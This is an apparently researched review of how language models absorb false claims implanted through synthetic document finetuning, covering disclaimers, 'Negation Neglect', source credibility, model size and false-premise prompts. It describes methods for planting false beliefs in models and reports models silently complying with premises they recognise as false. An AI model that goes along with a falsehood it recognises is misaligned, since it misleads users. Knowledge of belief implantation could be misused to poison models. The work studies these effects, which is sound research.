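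Reality drift doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of holding a false belief. Putting a masked tag at the start of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed much of it. In Qwen, the average probability that made-up things were real fell from 59 per cent without the tag to 28 per cent with it. Slocum and colleagues' models may therefore have drifted less than Sutradhar and Roger's.

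The stage at which the model is trained on the documents also matters. SDF normally starts from a finished assistant, but Nutter and colleagues also trained a model on the documents before the finetuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This model assigned about a 95 per cent probability that the things invented in the documents were real, as high as with ordinary SDF. But its average for unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's that was not trained on the documents.

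They also tried a cheaper substitute, which they call grafting. They learn the change in weights, Δ, on the original text predictor and then add it to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

For comparison, another model was trained with ordinary SDF until it agreed with the five false claims about as often as the grafted model did. The gap between real and made-up things was 81 points in the grafted model and 60 in the SDF model. This suggests that a model can accept at least some implanted falsehoods as real and still keep most of its ability to recognise others as false.

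### Do related statements move too?

All these measurements test whether the model marks an implanted claim as true. If the claim has joined the model's wider knowledge, it should also change which related claims the model marks as true. Of these studies, only the LessWrong study tests this with probes. For each implanted claim, its author had a language model generate 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, along with their negations, and checked them by hand. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. The table gives average probe scores before and after training.

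| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
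| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

*What happens when you train models on false facts* interprets the 8B model as more resistant to ripple effects, because the scores for related statements moved as expected only for the mathematics claim. But the other two claims were poor tests. The 8B model's score for the cake claim was still below one half after training, so there was no accepted claim to spread. The dwarf planet claim already had a high probe score before training, and the planet's discovery has little bearing on school curricula. Only the mathematics claim went from doubtful to accepted in this model, and its related statements rose in score while their negations fell.

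The smaller model's wider spread is only partly real. Unrelated statements moved too, and simple false statements rose by 0.06 to 0.10, enough to account for the whole change around the dwarf planet. But a general rise can't explain why the negations of the mathematics statements fell by 0.22. Unrelated statements moved less in the 8B model. This is what one would expect if its knowledge were better organised, but two models and 20 statements per category are too few to establish a trend with model size.

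The study also reports that extreme scores were the least stable. Statements that began low tended to rise and those that began high tended to fall, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between starting score and change for the related statements and −0.39 for their negations. This sounds like evidence against the resistance prediction, since confident beliefs should be the hardest to move. But any noisy measurement produces the same pattern. A statement with an unusually high first score probably got there partly by luck, and its next score will tend to be closer to the average. This is regression to the mean. If the scores are equally spread out before and after training, and r is the correlation between them, then the correlation between starting score and change is

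−√((1 − r)/2)

With r = 0.5, this gives −0.5 even if training has no systematic effect. For noise alone to produce −0.67, it would have to scramble the scores almost completely, lowering r to about 0.1.

Other mechanical effects could account for the rest. Training pulled true and false statements closer together, and a general squeeze towards the middle moves extreme scores the most. A related statement that starts at 0.95 also has little room to rise. The study's unrelated statements showed no such trend, which counts against noise or a general squeeze as the full explanation, but not against this ceiling effect. A better test would score each statement in two wordings, using one to sort the statements by starting score and the other to measure the change. Noise in the sorting scores would then not affect the measured change.

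A large shift isn't the same as weak resistance. In the 8B model, the cake claim moved by 0.38, far more than the dwarf planet claim did, but still ended up closer to undecided than to true.

On this evidence, plausible implants join the model's ordinary knowledge at least in being represented as true. Several of them pass the strict probe, which was designed to expose them, and in the one good test in the 8B model, related statements shifted with the claim. Egregious implants look more like additions beside the existing structure. The strict probe detects them, and the truth they were meant to replace can survive alongside them, as with the inverse cube law. To show that any implant had become a connected representation, researchers would have to switch the model's internal representation of the claim between true and false, as Nanda and colleagues switched the state of a single disc in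 Othello. They would then check whether the model's answers about orbits, ovens or golf results changed to match.

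## What makes a model discount a false claim during training?

SDF implants most false claims, but egregious ones less firmly, so something in the model resists them. The model may discount a claim because it is improbable or because it contradicts too much else the model has learned. It might also discount text that comes from a doubtful source or is openly labeled false. Researchers have varied most of these conditions separately, and some that would matter a great deal to a human reader have very little effect on the model.

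### Prior plausibility

Slocum and colleagues tested how well their two measures of prior plausibility predicted the success of each of their 24 implants. The first measure, the unmodified model's rating out of ten, was a fairly weak predictor. The second, the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, was much better, accounting for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims on most tests (r² near 0.6).

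This relationship could arise without the model judging anything. Suppose training multiplied the odds of every false claim by 1,000. A claim with starting odds of 1 to 10 would end at 100 to 1, while one with starting odds of 1 to 100,000 would end at 1 to 100. Plausibility would then predict success very well, even though training had treated both claims the same way. The weaker result for the rating also fits this explanation, since the rating is closer to a considered opinion. But a ten-point scale is coarse, and success was measured partly with multiple-choice questions, which gives the probability an advantage.

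Editing studies show a similar pattern. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, call a new fact "perplexing" to the extent that the model finds it improbable before the edit. They compare this with how improbable it remains afterwards:

perplexingness = −log P_before(o* | s, r)

ineffectiveness = −log P_after(o* | s, r)

Here s is the subject, r the relation and o* the new object. On 2,000 false statements from CounterFact, the two quantities correlated in all twelve combinations of three models and four methods, though often weakly (from 0.06 to 0.64). On a second set of 198 statements about categories, the correlations for LoRA, the kind of finetuning SDF normally uses, were between 0.76 and 0.89. In early tests, the probability of the original fact had no significant relationship with success. This fits poorly with the resistance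 prediction, which implies that a truth the model holds firmly should be harder to displace than one it holds loosely.

Improbable text can also have a more lasting effect on a model. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that invented facts conflicting with a model's knowledge persisted through tens of thousands of further training updates. Mundane versions of the same facts and versions with jumbled words faded sooner. A mundane fact is already close to what the model predicts, so it may change the weights very little. A model can retain a claim without believing it, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model doesn't absorb text that conflicts with its knowledge.

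### How much text it takes

SDF typically needs 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, before belief appears. Belief in egregious claims was still growing at 40,000 documents, the most that Slocum and colleagues tried. Scores were also still growing on a harder test, in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false versions and chooses between them.

The number of documents probably matters less than the amount and variety of text. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports good results with about 9,600 documents. They were around four times as long as Slocum and colleagues' documents, so the total of 20.5 million tokens was about the same as theirs. With that total fixed, training three times on a smaller set of documents often changed the model's behaviour more than training once on a larger set.

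If a model had rejected a claim, further training on documents asserting it would presumably stop increasing the model's belief at some point. These experiments have not shown such a plateau. Models seem to start further from believing egregious claims, but still move towards them, as one would expect if each document shifted belief slightly.

### Improbable or well connected?

None of this shows whether contradicting related facts makes a claim harder to implant, beyond the effect of the claim's improbability. Ge and colleagues' category statements come close to testing this. Each belongs to a chain such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Calling a British Shorthair a dog leaves the wider classification intact, but calling a cat a plant contradicts most of what a model has learned about how cats move, eat and breed. The models also assigned significantly lower probabilities to the more abstract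 statements, so either the contradictions or the improbability could make those statements harder to implant.

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) measures a subject's fame separately from its connections. It measures fame by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and connections by how many links the subject has in the Wikidata database and how many two-step paths join it to the object. None of these is a measure of the new claim's probability.

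Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found what looks like the opposite of the resistance prediction. They built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts that share its answer. They used LoRA to teach four models false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France. For other facts up to five links away, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than obscure ones.

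Popular facts were not the safest, though they should have been if connections held facts in place. But most of the flips were collateral damage, since nobody trained the models on replacements for the facts that flipped. Many questions also share a popular answer, so an update that disturbs it for one question may disturb it for others. Similar names explain only a small part of the damage. Pairs of entities with nearly identical names flipped about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for dissimilar ones, but they made up less than 1 per cent of the pairs.

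No study so far has separated the effect of a claim's low plausibility from the effect of how many related facts it contradicts. Slocum and colleagues tested two measures of plausibility but did not measure the number of contradicted facts. A crude first test would be to count those facts for each of their 24 claims and check whether the count predicts any of the variation in implantation that probability leaves unexplained. Until that is done, the difficulty of implanting a false inverse cube law is weak evidence that the true law's many consequences make it harder to displace.

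### Sources that look reliable

Training can teach a model to make more use of some texts than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of these aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, which in this example would describe "xyz" as a queen, while definitions with the second tag never did.

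In the next stage of training, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags but saw no questions about them. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them afterwards.

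The direction of the weight updates may be part of the explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients for a definition with those for questions about the same alias, using a cosine measure like the one Qin and colleagues applied to pairs of facts. The gradients were better aligned when the definition carried the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on that definition. Training on such a definition therefore also pushes the model towards answers that match it. A probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias, which makes it less likely that the model checks the source when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete, and one result doesn't fit it well. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one.

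Models also acquire such preferences during their original training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people in different styles and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on both versions. They counted how often the model gave one style's version a higher probability, so 50 per cent means no preference. The newspaper style received the higher probability in 63.9 per cent of comparisons with the novel style and 60.7 per cent of those with the social media style. Correctly spelled text received it in 59.5 per cent of comparisons with poorly spelled text.

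Li and colleagues argue that models favour features of text that were associated with agreement in past data. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the novels or the newspapers. When both had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine neutral biographies agreed with the novel for every one that agreed with the newspaper, the preference reversed. The model had evidently learned which texts tend to agree with the rest, so a large body of consistent falsehood could teach it to favour the wrong ones.

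Slocum and colleagues found that credibility had very little effect on SDF. Belief hardly changed whether the people and institutions in their documents were real and well known, fictional, or left out. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

These findings are compatible. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the training data supported two versions of a fact equally, so a modest preference could determine which one the model adopted. SDF trains a model on 40,000 documents that all agree, so such a preference can make little difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' new definitions had no conflicting versions either, but their tags had perfectly indicated reliability, while a famous name in a web page is a poor indicator.

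### Documents that admit to being false

Slocum and colleagues found that explicit warnings in training documents reduced models' belief in egregious false claims but had little effect on more plausible ones. One warning, placed at the top of every document, stated that the text was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The results were similar when the researchers put warnings in training conversations instead of documents.

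When the researchers asked the model whether a document was trustworthy, it found the disclaimer and recognised that the document was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the model still learned the claim. It may not use this ability during training, or it may recognise the falsehood and absorb the claim anyway.

Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues (2026) extended this experiment and named the effect Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated documents that treated each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after the text saying it was fabricated. In a stronger version, they also put a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They trained a separate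 copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of four kinds. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No training on the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version | 39.9% |
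| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |

Repeating the warning around every sentence made little difference. The effect also appeared in the other models tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and with other labels, such as a note that the story was fiction or had a 3 per cent chance of being true. With these labels, a smaller Qwen model's belief in the false claims rose from 12 per cent to more than 97 per cent. One Qwen model also learned harmful behaviour from conversations that came with a warning never to behave that way, although not every model did.

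Putting the denial in the sentence itself did work. When new documents stated that Sheeran did not win the race, or otherwise treated a claim as a myth, belief was 0 per cent for the Sheeran claim and 7 per cent for the other claim tested, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. After training on many denials, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist when answering open questions but still filled in "dentist" when completing sentences about him. Leaving out dentistry-related words when calculating the training error reduced belief in this claim to 1.6 per cent.

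The difference makes sense in terms of next-token prediction. In "Sheeran did not win", the model learns to predict the denial itself. When a document instead opens with a warning, a later sentence still reads "Sheeran won", and training makes "won" more probable there. The model could learn to predict "won" only after a warning, or everywhere. Both fit the training documents equally well because the warning is always present.

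Mayne and colleagues tested which of these solutions training tends to produce, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. This model predicted held-out documents as well as a model trained without the questions (both had an error of 1.12, down from 2.00), but it did not believe the claim. When they removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. A model can therefore fit the documents without believing the claim, but ordinary training moves it away from that solution. Mayne and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards representing claims as true, and they don't explain where it comes from.

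### Objections to Negation Neglect

Readers of the work have asked how a model that neglects warnings could know that Harry Potter is fictional. One answer is that the original training data contains many documents that describe the books as books, which is closer to a denial within the sentence than to a warning label. Mayne and colleagues also mixed documents that supported a claim with an equal number that denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more egregious claims fell to nearly zero. Models may normally learn to keep fiction separate from such competing text, which SDF does not supply.

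Another objection is that finetuning with LoRA on one subject, at a fairly high learning rate, differs a great deal from pretraining on varied text. During pretraining, a model that learned to predict "Sheeran won" in every context would make worse predictions on every accurate report of the race, so training would push it to take the context into account. Changing the rank of the LoRA adapter, up to 64, made little difference. Nobody has yet run the experiment at the scale and learning rate of pretraining, so the finding may be specific to narrow finetuning.

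The documents are also unusual in denying each statement right after making it. Hardly any text on the internet does this, so a model has had little chance to learn what such denials imply. Mayne and colleagues tried on a small scale to teach this by example, with mixed or negative results. They also looked for the effect in naturally occurring text, using retracted scientific papers. In some cases, a model repeated the retracted finding when asked about the subject but correctly reported the retraction when asked about the paper. The training data may also have contained copies of the papers from before the retraction, which would explain this equally well.

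Training on "this story is false: Sheeran won" has a very different effect from training on "Sheeran did not win", even though both deny the same thing. Some have argued that heavy denial can be a reason to take a claim more seriously, since people rarely deny something nobody has suggested. That could justify a small increase in belief, but it can't explain why the two wordings have such different effects.

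### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that repeated a false claim, but began each with a system prompt that described the false story, labelled it false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When tested without this prompt, the model did not believe the claim, even if it was plausible. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of a document, instead of a conversation, lowered belief but did not eliminate it for every class of claim.

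Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model play a character who is pretending, and that training then changes the parts of the network that produce that character, leaving the model's ordinary, truthful character the same. The idea is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine where in the network the changes happened.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt left the model little to learn. If the prompt has just stated that cakes bake at 450°F, the model already gives "450" a high probability in the reply. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. If the prompt raises the probability of "450" from 0.001 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.999 to 0.1.

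*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument for training on preferences between responses. Let π₀ be the original model, x a question, y a response, C₀ a neutral prompt and Cₛ a prompt that asks for the unwanted content. The amount that the prompt already explains is

A(y) = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

If q is the distribution of responses that training aims for, then what remains to be learned is

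log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, Cₛ)] = log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C₀)] − A(y)

The better the prompt predicts the response, the larger A is and the smaller the remaining update. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why models trained with a prompt asking for an unwanted trait showed less of that trait when the prompt was removed. Only prompts whose meaning matched the trait worked, and the model may still show the trait when something in the context triggers it.

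The two accounts differ on whether the model has to be told to pretend. In a short experiment outside their main study, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and excluded it from the training loss. The assistant's reply still contained a full document, as in the main study. Belief in the claim did not rise at all, although the setup they describe includes no instruction to pretend. This favours the simpler account, in which the model needs no such instruction.

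Sutradhar and Roger provide a second test, because their training put each claim in a marked section of the prompt, excluded that section from the training error, and never told the model to pretend. When the section was missing, the model's belief in the claims stayed at its original level at the lowest of three learning rates but rose at the two higher rates. A prompt that explains most of a document still leaves some error, and larger training steps would turn more of that error into a lasting change. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the marked section, because the full training mixture also included ordinary requests answered by the original model, which help keep its beliefs in place.

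A constant opening does not by itself prevent belief, even though the model could tie the claim to it. Standard SDF starts documents with a short tag, and the model still believes the claim when the tag is missing. Unlike the prompts that prevented belief, the tag carries no information about the claim. Slocum and colleagues also tried excluding longer openings, such as a summary of the document or its first third, from the training loss, and some of these changes weakened belief.

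Their disclaimers are harder to explain, because the longer version also summarised the false story and still had little effect on plausible claims. If the summary was included in the training error like the rest of the document, the model was learning to produce the falsehood there too. A confident retelling of a story is also less predictable after a notice that the story is false than after an instruction to pretend. Role-playing may still contribute. A direct test would compare an instruction to pretend with a neutral description that made the training text equally predictable.

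### Do models evaluate what they train on?

The information a model would need to evaluate its training text is often available, but training doesn't use it by default. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) describes a classifier that uses a model's internal features or outputs to sort incoming facts into novel, familiar and conflicting ones. When the researchers taught models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones, contradiction did not stop the models from updating. Conflicting facts severely damaged what the models had learned before, while facts that didn't conflict could often be added safely.

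Slocum and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can recognise and what affects its training. Before training, the Llama model rated the synthetic documents on most subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that carried a written warning, but it still came to believe them. A careful reader would have believed the claims less because of their source. Instead, the new beliefs changed how the models judged the source, and after training they rated the documents on their own subject as more realistic. For two claims, about the Kansas referendum and the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio, the models rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

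Slocum and colleagues found that teaching models about SDF didn't reduce their belief in implanted claims either. They tried it before implanting, by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF, and afterwards, by giving the post to models that already believed the claims. However, a model that can describe SDF may not recognise when SDF is being used on it, and these models weren't trained to act on such a suspicion.

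The best evidence that models do something like evaluating claims comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tags, in which the model made less use of new text from a source that had been unreliable. But the effect was small, and the model learned it from data in which distinguishing reliable from unreliable sources was useful. Resistance during training mostly seems to come from what the model already predicts.

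That pull can also explain why disclaimers work only for egregious claims. Believing a plausible claim everywhere changes few of a model's existing predictions, so a special rule for documents with a warning would help little. Believing an egregious claim everywhere requires a much larger change, so limiting the claim to those documents may be easier. The Vesuvius experiment and its counterparts for other claims fit this explanation, because belief returned most strongly for the most plausible claims once the researchers removed the opposing answers. Connections between facts could strengthen the pull if changing one prediction makes many others worse, but those errors will affect finetuning only if the training data includes some of those other predictions.

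## Do larger models resist false claims better?

Larger models are usually harder to mislead with a false claim in a prompt, but they learn false claims from training at least as readily as smaller models do, and in several experiments more readily. Both findings have exceptions, and none of these studies measured how tightly a model's knowledge is connected.

### False hints in a prompt

The idea that larger models resist false claims better comes largely from Samsami and colleagues. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral) on ten multiple-choice tests. They added a line to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the models could not reason in writing first.

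Their main measure divides the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy without the hint − accuracy with the hint) / accuracy without the hint

MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is a typical example. The accuracy of the Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 68 to 14 per cent, a relative drop of 79 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model fell from 82 to 58 per cent, a relative drop of 29 per cent. The table gives MMLU accuracies and relative drops for all eight models as percentages, with the drops worked out from the rounded accuracies in the paper's appendix.

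| Model | MMLU, no hint | MMLU, false hint | Relative drop, MMLU | Relative drop, LogiQA2 | Average relative drop, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 14 | 79 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 58 | 29 | 55 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42 | 2 | 95 | 75 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 18 | 64 | 92 | 70 |
| Phi-3 mini | 70 | 28 | 60 | 32 | 62 |
| Phi-3 medium | 76 | 41 | 46 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 25 | 58 | 62 | 73 |
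| Mixtral 8x22B | 68 | 35 | 49 | 68 | 63 |

On average, the larger model in each of the four families lost less accuracy when given a false hint. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the larger model lost more in all four families, and on MathQA it lost more in the Llama and Gemma families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 40 per cent of the MathQA questions correctly without a hint and almost none with a false one.

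The exceptions may arise because LogiQA2 and MathQA questions need working out, which this method of testing leaves no room for, whereas many MMLU questions ask for a fact that a model can recall at once. A model that only weakly favours the right answer will easily switch to a wrong one when given a false hint. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, also fits this explanation. The best model scored only 42 per cent on it without a hint, and no model scored above 4 per cent with a false one.

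### Resistance or just more knowledge?

A model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept a hint, so a larger model might lose less simply because it has to guess less often. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. It follows the false hint whenever it would have guessed, but never gives up an answer that it knows. Its accuracy then falls from k + (1 − k)/4 to k, and

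relative drop = [(1 − k)/4] / [k + (1 − k)/4]

This gets smaller as k grows, even though the model's resistance is perfect throughout. Dividing by the original accuracy therefore doesn't fully correct for differences in knowledge. But for the two Llama models on MMLU, lost guesses would produce drops of only 16 and 7 per cent, and the actual drops were 79 and 29 per cent. Both models must also have abandoned many answers that they would have got right without guessing, and the smaller one abandoned far more.

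Samsami and colleagues also checked whether the larger models were ignoring hints altogether. When the hint was correct, nearly every model scored close to 100 per cent on most tests. The larger Llama model rose from 82 to 99 per cent on MMLU, so it accepted the hint on almost all the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. In another experiment, they told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell to 18 per cent, while the smaller one's fell only to 43 per cent, which suggests the larger model followed the instruction better. The Gemma models were an exception. On ARC, a science test, the larger one scored 69 per cent when told to answer wrongly, up from 58 per cent normally.

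Memorisation is harder to rule out. When Samsami and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and left only the options, the larger Llama model still chose the right option 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This could mean that it had seen the test during training. To check, they compared a Llama model they had trained on the test with DCLM-7B, which had never seen it. Both stayed above chance without the questions, so the options themselves must contain clues. But they did not give false hints to the model trained on the test, so memorised answers might still be harder to dislodge.

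Samsami and colleagues infer from these results that larger models have sturdier world models. But they didn't examine the models' internals, and a large store of isolated but firmly held facts could produce the same results. One of their written examples is more suggestive. They asked two Llama models how the running time of Heapsort, a method of sorting a list, grows with the list's length n. Both correctly answered n log n. They then added a misleading hint that the first stage takes time proportional to n and dominates the total. The smaller model followed the hint and changed its answer. The larger one worked through both stages, found that the second took longer, and kept its answer. Connected knowledge should help in this way, by letting a model use one fact about the method to reject a false claim about another, but this is a single chosen example.

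### False claims and irrelevant words

Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested many sizes of two model families, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) and Pythia (14 million to 12 billion). It measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a token because it has appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. For example, a false statement that a city is in Germany might make "Germany" a more likely answer to a later question, and a random word in the prompt might also become more likely.

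The largest models were four times more resistant to false claims than the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Both trends followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the effect by the same factor. For example, if the influence of a false claim fell fourfold over a hundredfold increase in size, roughly the range of Cerebras-GPT, it would halve with each tenfold increase.

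This is better evidence than the hint experiment that larger models discount false claims in particular, because the same models became more sensitive to other parts of the prompt. It also helps to separate the effect of size from that of amount of training. The trends appeared both in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text, and in the Cerebras-GPT models, which were trained on more text in proportion to their size. Neither family was finetuned to follow instructions, so this resistance probably develops during pretraining. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that filtering by meaning and mechanical copying are separate behaviours. Their result doesn't show whether the filtering relies on links between facts or on stronger memory of each one.

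### Questions built on false premises

People seldom add a line naming the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. More often, they ask for help with something and have a fact wrong. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false premises in 21 subject areas and presented each in two ways. In one, the model saw only the false claim. In the other, the claim was part of a routine request that gave some background, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. They define the suppression rate as

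suppression rate = premises corrected alone but accepted in a task / premises corrected alone

GPT-5.1, for example, corrected 289 false premises when they appeared alone, but went along with 259 of them (90 per cent) when they appeared in a task.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
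| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

Resistance to false claims has no clear relationship with model size. Several developers don't publish parameter counts, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 corrected as many premises as GPT-5.1 when given them alone, and many more when they were part of a task. The premises were evidently easy enough for small models to recognise, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether larger models recognise more falsehoods. The compliance rates may also exaggerate how often a single request would succeed, because Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and the median number of attempts before a model complied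 ranged from one to four.

A model that goes along with a false premise may not have been persuaded by it. Chen and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen3.5-9B for 134 false premises that it corrected when they were presented alone but not when they were part of a task. Its activations at the false claim were almost identical in the two cases, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The claim's words were also about equally unpredictable for the model each time (a correlation of 0.96). The differences appeared later. In a task, attention to the claim in the early layers was only about 0.6 times as high, and by the middle layers the activations for correcting and complying had clearly separated.

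Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it. The surprise measurements support only part of this, because true statements can be surprising too. An intervention provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations when correcting and when complying, and added it to a middle layer while the model wrote its answer. The correction rate rose from 0 to 58.2 per cent, so the model must have had the necessary knowledge in many of these cases. Discouraging unrequested comments probably explains some of the silence too, and would have more effect on a model that follows instructions closely.

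Models of similar size can also differ greatly. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small model that runs on the user's device. On 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about the properties of something that doesn't exist, the model invented an answer 69.1 per cent of the time. Comparable small models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did so about 26, 13 and 7 per cent of the time. The on-device model rarely recognised that a question had no answer, but it was not generally reluctant or confused, since it refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 ordinary questions. The tenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates is larger than most of the differences that Samsami and colleagues found between model sizes, although the two tasks are not directly comparable.

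### Implanted facts in models of different sizes

The evidence from training suggests the opposite. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant six false claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Two of the claims were egregious, two were subtle, and two concerned events from before the models' training cutoff.

Larger models believed the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. On open questions, belief was high at every size and changed little as size increased. Belief rose with size on two other tests, in which the model chose between the true and false versions, either in a multiple-choice question or after reading full descriptions of both. Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen 3 both with and without written reasoning.

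They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family in the study, training the models on generated conversations because OpenAI doesn't offer training on plain documents. The largest model, GPT-4.1, showed especially strong belief in the false claims.

These results are harder to reconcile with the resistance prediction than a flat trend might suggest. A 1-billion-parameter model has probably learned little about Dustin Johnson's career, so an implanted claim about it has little to displace. A 70-billion-parameter model is more likely to have learned the facts. Training therefore had more existing knowledge to override in the larger models, yet they showed at least as much belief in the claims.

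The rising scores on the other two tests are weaker evidence, because those scores also depend on skill. A small model that had fully absorbed a claim might still lose track of two long descriptions and choose between them almost at random, so it would score lower than a large model for reasons unrelated to belief. The flat trend on open questions could hide differences between models, since most already scored near the top of the scale. Slocum and colleagues also report the trends for the six claims together, so the other four could mask a tendency of larger models to resist the two egregious ones.

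### Repeating a falsehood among truths

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) further trained the original Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 questions, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic writing, and the researchers varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

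They measured a model's preference between the two answers by the difference in their log probabilities:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(wrong answer | question)

A negative value means the model favours the falsehood. They also used the logit lens to see which answer each layer favoured, taking the difference between the scores of the two answers' first tokens and averaging it over the questions. The table shows the results after training.

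| Share of false texts | Wrong answers given, all sizes | Average score difference in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

A score difference of −7.3 means the model assigns the first token of the wrong answer about 1,500 times the probability of the first token of the correct one. The share of answers that matched neither option stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per cent. The false texts therefore mostly replaced correct answers with the chosen wrong ones, rather than just making the models uncertain.

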